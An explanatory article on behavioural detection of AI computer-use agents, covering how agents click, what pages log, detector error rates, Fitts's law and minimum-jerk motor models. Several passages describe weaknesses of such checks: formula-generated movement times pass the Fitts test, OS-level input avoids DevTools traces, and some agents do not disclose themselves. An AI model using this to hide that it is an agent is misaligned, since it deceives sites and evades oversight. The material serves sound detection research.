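# Human motor-control regularities as a test for humans and AI agents at a computer interface

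## How a person and an AI agent each produce a click, and what a website sees

People pointing at something on a screen take longer to reach a target that is small or far away, a relation known as Fitts's law. The speed of the hand rises and falls along a smooth, roughly bell-shaped curve. A web page can log much of this movement in a movement record, which contains the time-stamped cursor or touch positions, clicks and scrolls of a visit. Mouse dynamics, a branch of behavioural biometrics, uses such records to recognise individual users and to tell people from bots.

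Computer-use agents have made the second of those tasks harder. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop through its interface by choosing clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. Many older bots were simple scripts that only claimed to be browsers, and a site could often detect the mismatch before the page loaded. Agents typically run real browsers. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a measurement study of seven agents, reports that many of them send the same generic browser identification as ordinary users, that some run on the user's own computer and so connect from a home network, and that not all of them declare themselves. Network traces still help in some cases. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found irregular request headers in two of the six agent systems it examined. But when an agent uses a real browser on a home network,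 a site has to rely much more on what the visitor does on the page. How much can a record of that behaviour establish about who or what is controlling the browser?

Websites have commercial and security reasons to find out whether a visitor is an AI agent. An October 2026 report by The Verge, excerpted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), described JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab blocking agents from customers' accounts over security concerns, and Yelp admitting only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Some retailers, including Walmart, have made agreements that let Meta's agent shop on their sites. Whether a site blocks agents or admits selected ones, it needs to know which visitors are agents. Some users want their agent to get through, and all users want to avoid a block meant for someone else's agent.

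The law has so far given sites only limited help in keeping AI agents out. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an injunction against Perplexity. The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The ruling came at a preliminary stage and covers two anti-hacking statutes, leaving contract and tort claims open. The court let the ruling stand in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). For now, a site that wants to keep such agents out has more reason to detect them itself.

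Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include AI agents among these systems. An agent that may meet people during a task should disclose both that it is an AI and whom it acts for, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The duty is owed to natural persons, so it probably does not require an agent to identify itself to an automated checkout page.

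### A click made by hand

Suppose a shopper wants to press a "Buy" button about 600 pixels from the cursor. The eyes usually reach the button before the cursor does. The arm and wrist then move the mouse, typically with one large stroke that covers most of the distance and then one or more small corrections. Researchers call these strokes submovements. The whole movement often takes between half a second and a second, and the finger then holds the mouse button down for roughly a tenth of a second.

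A mouse detects its own movement, not the cursor's position. An optical sensor on its underside compares successive images of the desk to measure how far the mouse has slid, and the mouse reports these small displacements to the computer, commonly between 125 and 1,000 times a second. The operating system adds them up to place the cursor. By default, it often also applies pointer acceleration, so a fast push moves the cursor further than a slow push over the same distance. The cursor's path is therefore an altered copy of the hand's path, and the same person using the same hand can leave different records on two computers with different settings.

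The browser receives the cursor positions from the operating system, works out which page element is under the cursor, and sends the page a series of events. The page receives "pointermove" events as the cursor moves, "pointerdown" when the finger presses down, and "pointerup" when it lifts. It then receives a "click", which the code for the on-page button responds to. On a touchscreen, most of the "pointermove" events before the press are missing because the screen does not normally detect a finger moving through the air.

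### The same click made by an agent

An agent works in a loop. Software captures the current state of the page and passes it to a language model together with the user's instruction. The model outputs the next action, other software carries it out, and the loop begins again with the changed page.

Agents differ in how they represent the page to the model. Some use the page's structure, as recorded in the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. Kang and colleagues give the open-source agent Browser Use as an example. Page structure can also come from the accessibility tree, a more compact description that browsers maintain for screen readers, which lists buttons, links and text boxes with their labels. Other agents use screenshots. Kang and colleagues put the computer-use systems of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this group, along with the open-source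 agent Skyvern. Hybrid agents combine a screenshot with page structure, so the categories overlap, and Kang and colleagues classify hybrids by the source they rely on most.

This difference can affect the movement record. A button far down a long page may already be in the DOM, so an agent that works from page structure can select it without scrolling, while an agent that works from screenshots may need to scroll until the button is visible. Kang and colleagues built test pages based on such differences. On one page, a button appears only while the cursor hovers over the surrounding panel, which tests whether an agent finds the button by moving the mouse or by reading the underlying code. Another page is a quiz whose answer buttons have hidden labels that do not match their visible text.

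To click our "Buy" button, the model may output a short instruction to click at a pair of coordinates, or to click a numbered element whose position the software then looks up. An automation interface turns the instruction into browser events. Two common interfaces are Playwright, a programming library for controlling browsers, and the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a set of commands that Chrome accepts from outside programs. The interface can place the cursor on the button, press and release, and the page receives the same kinds of event that a mouse would cause. Browsers mark events as untrusted when a page's own scripts create them, but not when they come from input sent through the DevTools Protocol.

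The instruction gives an end point but no path, and nothing in the chain from model to browser requires the cursor to pass through the 600 pixels in between. The result may be a jump click, a click at a new position with no cursor path leading to it. Wang and colleagues observed direct jumps of this kind. A person produces a path as a by-product of moving their arm. If an agent's record contains anything resembling a human path, some piece of software generated it.

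An agent's parts can run on different machines. In the court's account, as Cooley summarises it, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the shop. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Other agents run their browser in the cloud, so the site receives requests from the provider's machines. The judges indicated that direct contact between a company's servers and the site might lead to a different legal result. The pointer events on the page could be identical in both arrangements.

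Some agents bypass the automation interface and send input through the operating system, at the level where mouse reports arrive. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) excludes such agents, citing Anthropic's Computer Use as an example, because their input passes through the browser's full input pipeline and lacks the side effects of the DevTools Protocol. Its findings about agents driven through the protocol may therefore not apply to agents that send input through the operating system.

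### What a page can record

Any page can run a script that listens for input events and sends them to the site's server. The main kinds are these:

| Input | What the page can log | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer movement | Position, and whether the device reports as mouse, pen or touch | Usually once per screen refresh, about 60 times a second on many screens |
| Mouse button or finger | Position, which button, times of press and release | Once for each press and release |
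| Keyboard | Which key, times of press and release | Once for each, with repeats while a key stays down |
| Scrolling | Position on the page, and wheel movement if a wheel caused it | About once per screen refresh |

Every event carries a timestamp. Browsers deliberately make their clocks less precise, because a malicious page could use very exact timing to infer secrets from the computer's behaviour. An ordinary page generally gets a resolution between a tenth of a millisecond and a millisecond, which is fine enough for most questions about hand movement. The number of recorded positions is a tighter limit than the timing.

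Kang and colleagues' logger, a typical case, records at most one mouse position every 16 milliseconds, to match a screen that refreshes 60 times a second. A movement of 0.6 seconds therefore leaves about 37 points, although a fast mouse may have sent 600 reports to the computer in that time. Positions also tend to be recorded in whole pixels, so the slowest apparent speed above zero between neighbouring samples is one pixel per 16 milliseconds, or about 62 pixels a second. This makes the slow corrections at the end of a movement look jagged. Acceleration and its rate of change are rougher still, because calculating each one requires another division by the short interval. Current browsers can give a page the intermediate positions that they merged into one event, but a logger that throttles its samples discards them.

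Researchers rarely feed such a log directly to a classifier. Wang and colleagues condensed each visit into 50 behavioural features covering typing, scrolling and the mouse, and added markers for whether each type of interaction occurred. If a visitor never moved the mouse, they gave the features that depend on mouse movement a placeholder value of −1. A detector can therefore use the absence of movement, which matters both for agents whose cursor jumps and for people who navigate by keyboard.

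A web page receives only part of the two chains described above. It has no access to the visitor's eyes, hand or desk, to what the visitor does in other programs, or to an agent's screenshots and model output. It generally loses track of the cursor when the cursor leaves the window. It also cannot determine where a cursor position came from, so a report from a physical mouse and one that software inserted at a lower level may arrive as the same event. A site can therefore only infer the cause of a movement from its form and timing.

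### Four questions about a visitor

"Is this visitor human?" can mean several things, and the evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another. A site might want to know:

1. whether a human hand produced the input;
2. whether the visitor is a particular person, such as the account holder;
3. whether the visitor is one unique person, and not someone on their fifth account;
4. whether an AI agent is acting.

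The first and the fourth are not opposites, because a conventional crawler is neither operated by hand nor an AI agent. This is why Kang and colleagues' classifier has separate classes for people, crawlers and each of the agents. A single visit can also involve both a person and an agent, when the person types the password and then lets the agent take over.

The second and third questions concern identity. A thief with a stolen password moves like a human, and so does a person who opens five accounts to collect five welcome discounts. A detector that correctly reports human movement on all five occasions does not stop that person. In a case like Amazon's, an agent does the clicking, but the account can belong to the right customer, who asked for the purchase. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, complains of the reverse problem, that a site may see the agent but never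 the person, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. The article also describes a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. This ID separates an agent's customers from one another but does not establish that any of them is a unique human being.

The first three questions concern verification, or establishing that a person is present or acting. The fourth concerns disclosure, or making known that an AI agent is acting, whether through its own declaration or through detection. Declarations can be quite strong evidence. Under Web Bot Auth, for instance, an automated client signs its web requests so that a site can check who runs it. But Wang and colleagues argue for behavioural detection because declarations are voluntary.

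### How to count a detector's mistakes

Most behavioural detectors score each visit by how agent-like it is, and the site chooses a threshold above which it treats the visitor as an agent. The following invented counts describe a detector that has scored 1,000 visits by people and 100 by agents.

| Score | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 5 |
| Middle | 80 | 15 |
| High | 20 | 80 |

If the site flags only high scores, it catches 80 of the 100 agents, a detection rate of 80%, and misses the other 20. It also flags 20 of the 1,000 people. Each of these is a false positive, a person wrongly classed as an agent or bot, so the false positive rate is 2%. If the site flags middle scores as well, the detection rate rises to 95%, but it flags 100 people and the false positive rate rises to 10%. The same detector produces both results, so a detection rate means little without the false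 positive rate that goes with it. Some studies treat "human" as the class to detect, and in those a false positive is an agent or bot wrongly classed as a person.

AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen agent visit a higher score than a randomly chosen human visit, with ties counting half. The table gives 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 such pairs. The agent has the higher score in 91,900 of them and ties in 7,300, so the AUC is (91,900 + 3,650) / 100,000, or about 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Even with an AUC of 0.96, this detector has to flag one person in ten to catch 95% of the agents.

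## Fitts's law: how long a person takes to reach a target

The time a cursor takes to reach a button is one of the simplest quantities a site can calculate from a movement record. Fitts's law is a short formula that predicts this time for a person using a mouse, based on the button's distance and size. A site can compare a visitor's times with its predictions, but how much this reveals depends on how closely ordinary people follow the law.

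### The original experiments

Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, suspected that the human motor system can handle only a limited amount of information per second, much as a telephone line can. Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, tested the idea with three tasks. In the first, 16 right-handed male students tapped two metal plates alternately with a stylus. They tried to score as many hits as they could in 15 seconds, with instructions to put accuracy before speed. Fitts varied the width of the plates and the distance between their centres. With a light stylus, the average movement took this many seconds:

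| Plate width | 2 inches apart | 4 inches apart | 8 inches apart | 16 inches apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inches | 0.180 | 0.203 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 1 inch | 0.212 | 0.260 | 0.357 | 0.481 |
| 0.5 inches | 0.281 | 0.372 | 0.469 | 0.595 |
| 0.25 inches | 0.392 | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.731 |

Distant plates and narrow plates took longer to hit, but the time depended almost entirely on the ratio of distance to width. Quarter-inch plates 2 inches apart took 0.392 seconds, and two-inch plates 16 inches apart took 0.388 seconds. In both cases the distance was eight times the width. Each doubling of the ratio added a similar amount of time, between about 0.10 and 0.14 seconds for ratios of four and above.

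A logarithm rises by a fixed amount each time its input doubles, so Fitts measured the difficulty of a movement in bits, as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. His tapping tasks ranged from 1 to 7 bits.

In the other two tasks, a different group of 16 men moved washers from one pin to another, and ten men and ten women moved pins between holes. Time rose with difficulty in both. Fitts also divided difficulty by time to get a rate, which peaked at roughly 10 to 12 bits per second and fell at the extremes of distance and width. He repeated the tapping task with a one-pound stylus, 16 times as heavy as the first. The time for the hardest movement rose only from 0.731 to 0.781 seconds. Fitts took this as evidence that control of the movement, not muscle strength, sets the limit. However, all the participants used the heavy stylus on their second day,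 so practice may have hidden some of the effect of the added weight.

### The formula and its terms

Researchers who study computer interfaces usually write the law as:

MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

MT is the average movement time. D is the distance from the starting point to the centre of the target, and W is the target's width. Many studies of rectangular buttons use the shorter side as W. The logarithm is the index of difficulty, in bits. The slope b is the movement time that each extra bit adds, and the intercept a is the part that does not depend on difficulty. Both constants vary with the person and the equipment, so researchers estimate them by fitting a straight line to measured times.

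Suppose a button is 480 pixels away and 32 pixels wide. Then D/W + 1 is 16, which is 2 to the power of 4, so the index of difficulty is 4 bits. If a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit, the average movement takes 0.1 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.7 seconds. If the same button were 992 pixels away, roughly twice as far, the index would be 5 bits and the movement would take 0.85 seconds, only about a fifth longer.

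Crossman and Goodeve proposed an early explanation in 1963 for why the time follows a logarithm, which Zheng and Wang describe in *Exploring Fitts' Law in Web Browsing*. In this model, the hand approaches the target in strokes that each take the same time and cover the same fraction of the remaining distance. If each stroke covers three quarters of what remains, a cursor that starts 480 pixels from the centre of a 32-pixel button is 120 pixels away after one stroke, 30 after two and 7.5 after three, which puts it inside the button. The same button four times as far away needs only one more stroke. Zheng and Wang describe the model as imperfect. Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2004), in *Towards a Standard for Pointing Device Evaluation*, go further and hold that no satisfactory theory of motor control explains the law, which they value because it fits the data.

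Fitts's index, log₂(2D/W), equals log₂(D/W) + 1. The modern index, called the Shannon form, moves the 1 inside the logarithm to give log₂(D/W + 1). For the button in the example, Fitts's index is 4.9 bits and the Shannon form is 4. Soukoreff and MacKenzie prefer the Shannon form because it usually fits the data better, matches the theorem by Claude Shannon that Fitts started from, and can never be negative. The last advantage is small in practice, because Fitts's index is negative only if the cursor starts inside the target. For distant targets, the two indexes differ by almost exactly one bit, so the choice between them changes the intercept but leaves the slope nearly the same.

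Researchers disagree about what the intercept means. Some have attributed it to reaction time, the button press or delays in the nervous system. Soukoreff and MacKenzie reject these explanations, partly because some experiments produce negative intercepts, and a delay can't be negative. They think most large intercepts come from faults in the method, and they advise researchers to explain any above 0.4 seconds.

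Beaudouin-Lafon, a computer scientist at Paris-Saclay, teaches that the law holds only for movements shorter than about a metre and targets wider than a fraction of a millimetre, which keeps the index of difficulty below about 12 bits. Clicking on a web page stays within that range, since even a one-pixel target at the far side of a 1,920-pixel screen has an index of 10.9 bits.

### From the stylus to the mouse

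Card, English and Burr, working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, were the first to apply the law to the mouse. For *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys* (1978), they asked five Stanford students to select highlighted words on a screen at distances of 1 to 16 centimetres. The students practised with each device until they had largely stopped improving, which took 1,200 to 1,800 trials. The researchers dropped one student who was much slower than the rest, so the results come from four people.

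The mouse was the fastest device, averaging 1.29 seconds from the first cursor movement to the button press, against 1.57 seconds for the joystick. It also had the lowest error rate, at 5%. Card and colleagues used a slightly different index, log₂(D/W + 0.5), and found that the average mouse time was 1.03 seconds plus 0.096 seconds per bit. This line explained 83% of the variance in average time across combinations of distance and target size. The slope was close to the 0.1 seconds per bit found in earlier studies of other hand movements. The team concluded that eye-hand coordination limits the speed, and that no future device was likely to be much faster.

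The intercept of 1.03 seconds is harder to accept. Card and colleagues said it included the time to adjust the grip and press the button, but Soukoreff and MacKenzie point out that it implies more than a second for even a very easy movement. The slope alone is also a poor measure of speed because it leaves out the intercept. The reciprocal of the slope, 0.096, is about 10.4 bits per second, but the full equation gives 1.41 seconds for a 4-bit movement, or only 2.8 bits per second.

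For comparing devices, Soukoreff and MacKenzie therefore recommend throughput, the index of difficulty divided by the movement time. They calculate it for each combination of distance and width, average the results for each person, and then average across people. The width on the screen does not show how precisely people aimed, because they tend to use only part of a large, easy target and sometimes miss a small one. To correct for this, Soukoreff and MacKenzie replace W with an effective width, which is 4.133 times the standard deviation of the movements' endpoints. If the endpoints follow a normal distribution, about 96% of them fall within this width.

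If a person's clicks on the 32-pixel button have a standard deviation of 6 pixels, the effective width is about 25 pixels and the effective difficulty is 4.35 bits instead of 4. With a movement time of 0.7 seconds, the throughput is 6.2 bits per second. That is higher than the averages of 3.7 to 4.9 bits per second reported in the mouse studies that Soukoreff and MacKenzie reviewed and that followed this method. Twenty-four papers that did not follow it reported throughputs from 2.55 to 12.5 bits per second, largely because they calculated the figure in different ways.

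The method comes from a standard by ISO, the international standards body. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2012) replaced that standard and defines the index of difficulty as log₂((d + w)/w), which is the Shannon form written another way. ISO confirmed the document in 2022. A website can record where on a button each click landed, but it cannot follow the method exactly because it often cannot determine which button a person was aiming at when they missed.

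### Averages and single movements

All of these results describe averages. In a laboratory, each person repeats the same movement many times, and Soukoreff and MacKenzie suggest 15 to 25 repetitions for each combination of distance and width. A visitor to an online shop, however, clicks "Buy" once, without being told to hurry.

Chapuis, Blanch and Beaudouin-Lafon (2007), in *Fitts' Law in the Wild*, measured how people point when nobody has set them a task. Software running in the background recorded 24 expert computer users for several weeks to several months. It captured more than 2 million movements, and the researchers knew the target's size for about 470,000 of them. They timed each movement from the end of the last pause of more than 0.3 seconds away from the target to the button press.

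Fitts's law holds in everyday use, but the pattern is clear only after a lot of averaging. Difficulty accounted for only about 12% of the variance in movement time across single movements. When Chapuis and colleagues sorted the movements by difficulty and averaged them in 100 groups of roughly 4,700 each, difficulty accounted for 98% of the variance using the Shannon form of the index and 97% using Fitts's original.

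Individual movement times vary widely around these averages. One user made 3,179 movements of nearly equal difficulty, between 3.6 and 3.85 bits. They took 1.27 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.70 seconds. The distribution peaked near 0.93 seconds and had a long tail of slow movements.

Everyday pointing was also slower than laboratory pointing. The average of the individual fits was 0.627 seconds plus 0.174 seconds per bit, which gives 1.32 seconds for a 4-bit movement. Much of the extra time seems to come from thinking. After stopping on the target, people waited 0.28 seconds on average before clicking. They took about 0.17 seconds longer on buttons that close or minimise a window than on title bars, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in shape, and most of the delay came just before the click. Chapuis and colleagues suggest that people were checking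 before an action that is harder to undo.

Paths were also less direct than in a laboratory experiment that the researchers used for comparison. Among movements of at least 100 pixels, one in ten covered about 2.5 times the direct distance or more, while 90% of movements in the laboratory covered less than 1.18 times. When the researchers kept only fairly straight movements with few pauses and a quick click, the fit to Fitts's law came close to typical laboratory values.

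Zheng and Wang's study used data closer to what a website would collect. A script on a web forum logged the mouse movements of 1,047 visitors, and the researchers analysed those that ended in a click on a text link. Averages of 180 movements followed the law closely, with a correlation of 0.98. The times of single movements differed from the predicted times by 46% on average, but averaging at least 40 movements reduced the error to about 10%. Movement times also varied more for harder targets, which made them less predictable.

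| Setting | What the clock measured | Intercept a (seconds) | Slope b (seconds per bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory text selection, 1978 | First cursor movement to button press | 1.03 | 0.096 |
| Everyday desktop use | End of last long pause to button press | 0.627 | 0.174 |
| Everyday use, fairly straight and quick movements only | End of last long pause to button press | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Web forum | First to last cursor movement before the click | 0.048 | 0.146 |

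The slopes from the two field studies are fairly similar, but the intercepts differ by more than half a second. Much of this difference probably comes from how the studies timed movements. Zheng and Wang left out the wait before the button press and treated any gap of 0.1 seconds or more as the start of a new movement. A site that took its "human" intercept from one study but timed its visitors using the other's method would misjudge almost everyone.

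Individuals also differ. Across the 36 combinations of user and equipment that Chapuis and colleagues recorded, the slope ranged from 0.112 to 0.236 seconds per bit and the intercept from 0.155 to 1.041 seconds. Zheng and Wang recruited a smaller sample, in which one man had a slope of 0.226 with a mouse and 0.097 with a touchpad. They suspect that touchpad users cross long distances in several swipes and that the log captured only the last one. The law also fits some people badly for physical reasons, such as a tremor.

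### Using the law as a test

To use the law as a test, a site needs the distance, target width and movement time for each of a visitor's clicks. It can then fit a line through the times and check whether the slope is above zero, as it should be for a person. The precision of the estimated slope depends on three things: how widely single times scatter around the line (s), how much the targets vary in difficulty (σ, the standard deviation of the index), and the number of clicks (n). The standard error of the slope is approximately:

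SE = s / (σ√n)

Suppose the times scatter by 0.15 seconds, the difficulties by 1 bit, and the visitor clicks 20 times. The standard error of the slope is then 0.15/√20, or about 0.034 seconds per bit, so a true slope of 0.15 is more than four standard errors above zero. If the site sets its threshold so that only 5% of visitors with a slope of zero pass, more than 99% of people with a slope of 0.15 will pass. But the 95% range for the estimate runs from about 0.08 to 0.22 seconds per bit. That covers most of the slopes Chapuis and colleagues found, so the test could not be used to tell one ordinary user from another.

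But a scatter of 0.15 seconds requires very regular pointing. With the scatter of 0.70 seconds that Chapuis and colleagues measured for one user, the standard error after 20 clicks is about 0.16 seconds per bit, slightly more than the slope. A site that flagged everyone who failed the test would then have a false positive rate of about 75%.

Restoring the original precision would take about 430 clicks. If the page's links were similar in size and close together, so that difficulty varied by only half a bit, it would take four times as many. Zheng and Wang's data contained 5,270 usable movements from 1,047 visitors, or about five each. A site could reduce the scatter by discarding slow or winding movements, but that would leave even fewer clicks.

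The test works much better against crude automation. If a program takes exactly half a second for every movement, its times have no scatter, so a handful of clicks is enough to show that the slope is zero. The lack of variation also distinguishes it from a person. A program that picks its times at random from a human range, regardless of the target, is harder to catch. Its slope is also zero, but the scatter makes this hard to see, so the site again needs hundreds of clicks.

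A single movement can reveal a program if it takes an impossibly short time. A cursor that covers 480 pixels to a 32-pixel button in 0.02 seconds has a throughput of 200 bits per second, more than 40 times the averages for people using a mouse. The site has to consider distance as well as time, though. About 3.5% of the movements in the forum data lasted less than 0.048 seconds, probably because a short pause had separated the main stroke from a small final adjustment. The law does not apply to a jump click, which involves no movement.

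A program that draws its movement times from the formula passes the test, because the test measures only agreement with the formula. The formula is public, and both the site and the software that clicks on a target can get the target's distance and size. Researchers have built simulated users that reproduce the law for legitimate purposes such as testing interfaces. A failed test can therefore be good evidence against ordinary pointing by hand, but a passed test shows only that the times depend on distance and width much as a person's do. The test also ignores how the cursor moves on the way to the target. A cursor that glides to the button at constant speed in 0.7 seconds gets the same result as one that takes the same time but speeds up and slows down like a hand.

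## Minimum jerk and later models: the shape of a single movement

Fitts's law predicts how long a movement takes, but not where the cursor is along the way. Other models describe the movement itself, and the simplest is the minimum-jerk profile, the smoothest possible movement between two points. Real hand movements resemble this profile but depart from it in several regular ways, and these departures are more useful than the profile itself for telling a person from a program.

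### The smoothest possible movement

Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed the minimum-jerk model of arm movements in 1985. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, which passengers feel when a driver suddenly brakes. The model assumes that a person who moves a hand from one point to another in time T, starting and ending at rest, chooses the movement with the least total squared jerk:

C = ∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt, from t = 0 to t = T

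If x(t) is the movement with the lowest cost C, then adding a tiny deviation that leaves the position, velocity and acceleration at both ends unchanged cannot reduce C. Subtracting it cannot reduce C either, so the first-order change in C must be zero. Integrating by parts three times shows that this holds for every such deviation only if the sixth derivative of x(t) is zero throughout. The movement must then be a polynomial of degree five or less, and the position, velocity and acceleration at the start and end determine its six coefficients.

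Let s = t/T be the fraction of the time that has passed, and D the distance. Because the hand starts at rest with no acceleration, the terms in s and s² disappear, which leaves x = x₀ + D(as³ + bs⁴ + cs⁵). The conditions at the end are:

- a + b + c = 1, so that the hand arrives at the target
- 3a + 4b + 5c = 0, so that its velocity is zero
- 6a + 12b + 20c = 0, so that its acceleration is zero

The only solution is a = 10, b = −15 and c = 6. The position and speed are therefore:

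x = x₀ + D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

v = (D/T) × 30s²(1 − s)²

These are the standard formulas, which *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* also gives. For a movement of 400 pixels in 0.6 seconds, they produce these values:

| Time (seconds) | Distance covered (pixels) | Speed (pixels per second) | Acceleration (pixels per second²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 41 | 703 | 6,250 |
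| 0.30 | 200 | 1,250 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 359 | 703 | −6,250 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

A cursor at constant speed would travel at 667 pixels per second and cover 100 pixels in the first quarter of the time, instead of the 41 pixels covered in a minimum-jerk movement. The peak speed of a minimum-jerk movement is always 1.875 times the average speed and comes at the midpoint. On a two-dimensional screen, the horizontal and vertical positions follow the same formula, so the path is a straight line. The model does not predict how long the movement takes, so the duration has to come from a measurement or from a rule such as Fitts's law.

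Flash and Hogan compared the model with measurements of people moving a hand in a horizontal plane, either directly from one point to another, through an intermediate point, or around an obstacle. The direct movements were roughly straight and had bell-shaped speed curves, as the model predicts. On curved movements, people slowed down where the path bent most sharply. The model worked for the position of the hand but not for the angles of the joints, although the muscles act on the joints.

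### Corrections near the target

Fischer, Fleig and colleagues (2021) point out in *Optimal Feedback Control for Modeling Human-Computer Interaction* that the experiment behind the model did not involve corrective submovements. Clicking on a small button usually involves them. To test the model on a mouse, they used recordings of 7,732 movements by 12 people, who moved a cursor back and forth between two targets. The recordings contain a position every 2 milliseconds, and the tasks ranged from 2 to 8 bits in difficulty.

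Minimum jerk fitted the first rapid stroke very well, but not the rest of the movement. In one example, a participant moved 765 pixels to a target 51 pixels wide. The best-fitting minimum-jerk curve lasted 0.446 seconds, after which the simulated cursor rested on the target. The participant's cursor was still moving at that point, and its speed had a second, smaller peak from a correction. Stretching the curve to cover the whole movement made the fit much worse, because the simulated cursor drifted slowly to the target and arrived at the last moment. The first stroke took up a smaller share of the movement time when the target was narrower, but distance did not affect that share.

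In 1899, the psychologist Robert Woodworth distinguished these two phases, a fast initial movement and a slower one in which people use their eyesight to home in on the target. In 1988, David Meyer and colleagues explained how people might divide their time between the two. A very fast first stroke is likely to land far from the target and need a long correction, while a very slow one takes too long, so the total time is shortest at a speed in between. Meyer's team tested the idea by having people turn a knob, and treated a drop in speed below a threshold as the boundary between the two phases.

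A threshold can separate strokes only if the hand nearly stops between them, and people often begin a correction before the first stroke is over. *Short-time, Wavelet-inspired Mouse Submovement Detection* (Ham and Boudaoud, 2026) describes a method for separating overlapping strokes. The method finds the bell-shaped pulse that best matches part of the speed curve, subtracts it, and repeats the process on what remains. Ham and Boudaoud applied it to about 6,500 trials in which 13 people aimed at stationary targets in a first-person shooting game. Fewer than 1% of trials contained seven or more strokes, and strokes overlapped more in trials with more strokes.

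These counts are estimates. Nobody can observe how many strokes a person's brain planned, so Ham and Boudaoud had to check their method's accuracy on synthetic movements. The count also depends on when the search stops, because stopping too early misses small corrections and stopping too late counts measurement noise as movement.

### Noise that grows with effort

Minimum jerk describes a smooth curve but doesn't explain why people would produce it. It is unclear what they gain from low jerk, or how the brain would add it up over a movement. In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed an explanation based on noise in the signals that the nervous system sends to the muscles. Stronger signals are noisier, and the standard deviation of a motor neuron's firing rate is roughly 10 to 25% of its average rate.

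Harris and Wolpert used simulations to find the commands that bring the hand to the target in a given time with the least scatter in its final position. The resulting speed curve was bell-shaped, much like the minimum-jerk curve. Sudden changes of speed need strong commands, and strong commands add noise, so reducing the scatter also makes the movement smooth. The curve stayed almost the same when they doubled or halved the inertia of the simulated arm. An advantage of this theory is that people can see how far they missed by and learn from it.

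Noise of this kind can also explain why movement time depends on the ratio of distance to target width, as Fitts found. Suppose movements of 400 pixels in 0.6 seconds end with a standard deviation of 8 pixels. To cover 800 pixels in the same time, a simple arm needs commands that are twice as strong at every moment. The noise also doubles, so the standard deviation rises to 16 pixels. A target twice as far away therefore has to be twice as wide for the person to hit it equally often in the same time.

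In a movement record, this noise appears as scatter that grows with speed. If the same person makes several fast and several slow movements over the same distance, the end points of the first strokes should be more spread out in the fast movements. A program that varies its end points by the same few pixels at every distance and speed does not produce this relationship.

### Feedback, and which errors people correct

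Harris and Wolpert's simulations fixed the commands before the movement began, but people watch the cursor and adjust. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that people correct an error only if it interferes with the task. Any correction takes effort and, because it is itself a motor command, adds noise. An older account, by contrast, assumes that the brain plans a path in advance and pushes the hand back whenever it strays.

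Suppose a button is 200 pixels wide and 20 pixels high. A cursor heading for a point 30 pixels left of the centre will still hit the button, so there is little reason to change course, but one heading 30 pixels above the centre will miss. Over many clicks, the end points should therefore scatter more horizontally than vertically.

In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), Todorov and Jordan tested the principle in simulations. In one, two points started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, but the task did not specify where. They always stopped close together, but where they met varied considerably. In another, a single point had to pass through two small targets on the way to a third. Its path varied more between the targets than at them, and shrinking one of the targets reduced the variation there. The results of an experiment with people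 closely matched that last prediction.

The theory predicts that repeated cursor movements to the same button will spread out on the way and come together near the end. A person who drifts to one side heads for the button from the new position instead of returning to the original line. If a program follows a planned path and adds the same amount of random noise at every point, its movements are as scattered at the button as they are halfway.

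Fischer and colleagues compared six models on their mouse data. The simplest treats the cursor as a weight that a spring pulls to the target. It fitted the speed curve worst, because a released spring pulls hardest at the start, whereas muscles need time to build up force. Feedback models predicted the cursor's average position better than minimum jerk did. A feedback model without noise predicted speed about as well as minimum jerk, while the versions with noise predicted it better and also reproduced much of the variation from one movement to the next.

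None of the six models, however, produced clear corrective submovements. The feedback models slowed gradually as they approached the target, without the second peak in speed that people showed. The estimated noise levels also depended on the rest of the model. When the researchers added a more realistic account of where people look, the estimated noise in the motor commands fell by about half, from an average of 2.52 to 1.18, while the fit stayed about as good. These values are settings that make a simulation match the data, so a site could not treat them as measurements of a visitor's nervous system.

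### Slowing down in bends

When people draw curves, they slow down in tight bends according to a fairly regular rule, the two-thirds power law:

V = K × R^(1/3)

V is the speed of the hand, K is a constant for the movement, and R is the radius of curvature, which is the radius of the circle that best matches the path at a given point. If the radius falls to an eighth, from 200 pixels to 25, the speed halves. The law is named after an equivalent version, in which angular speed is proportional to curvature to the power of two thirds.

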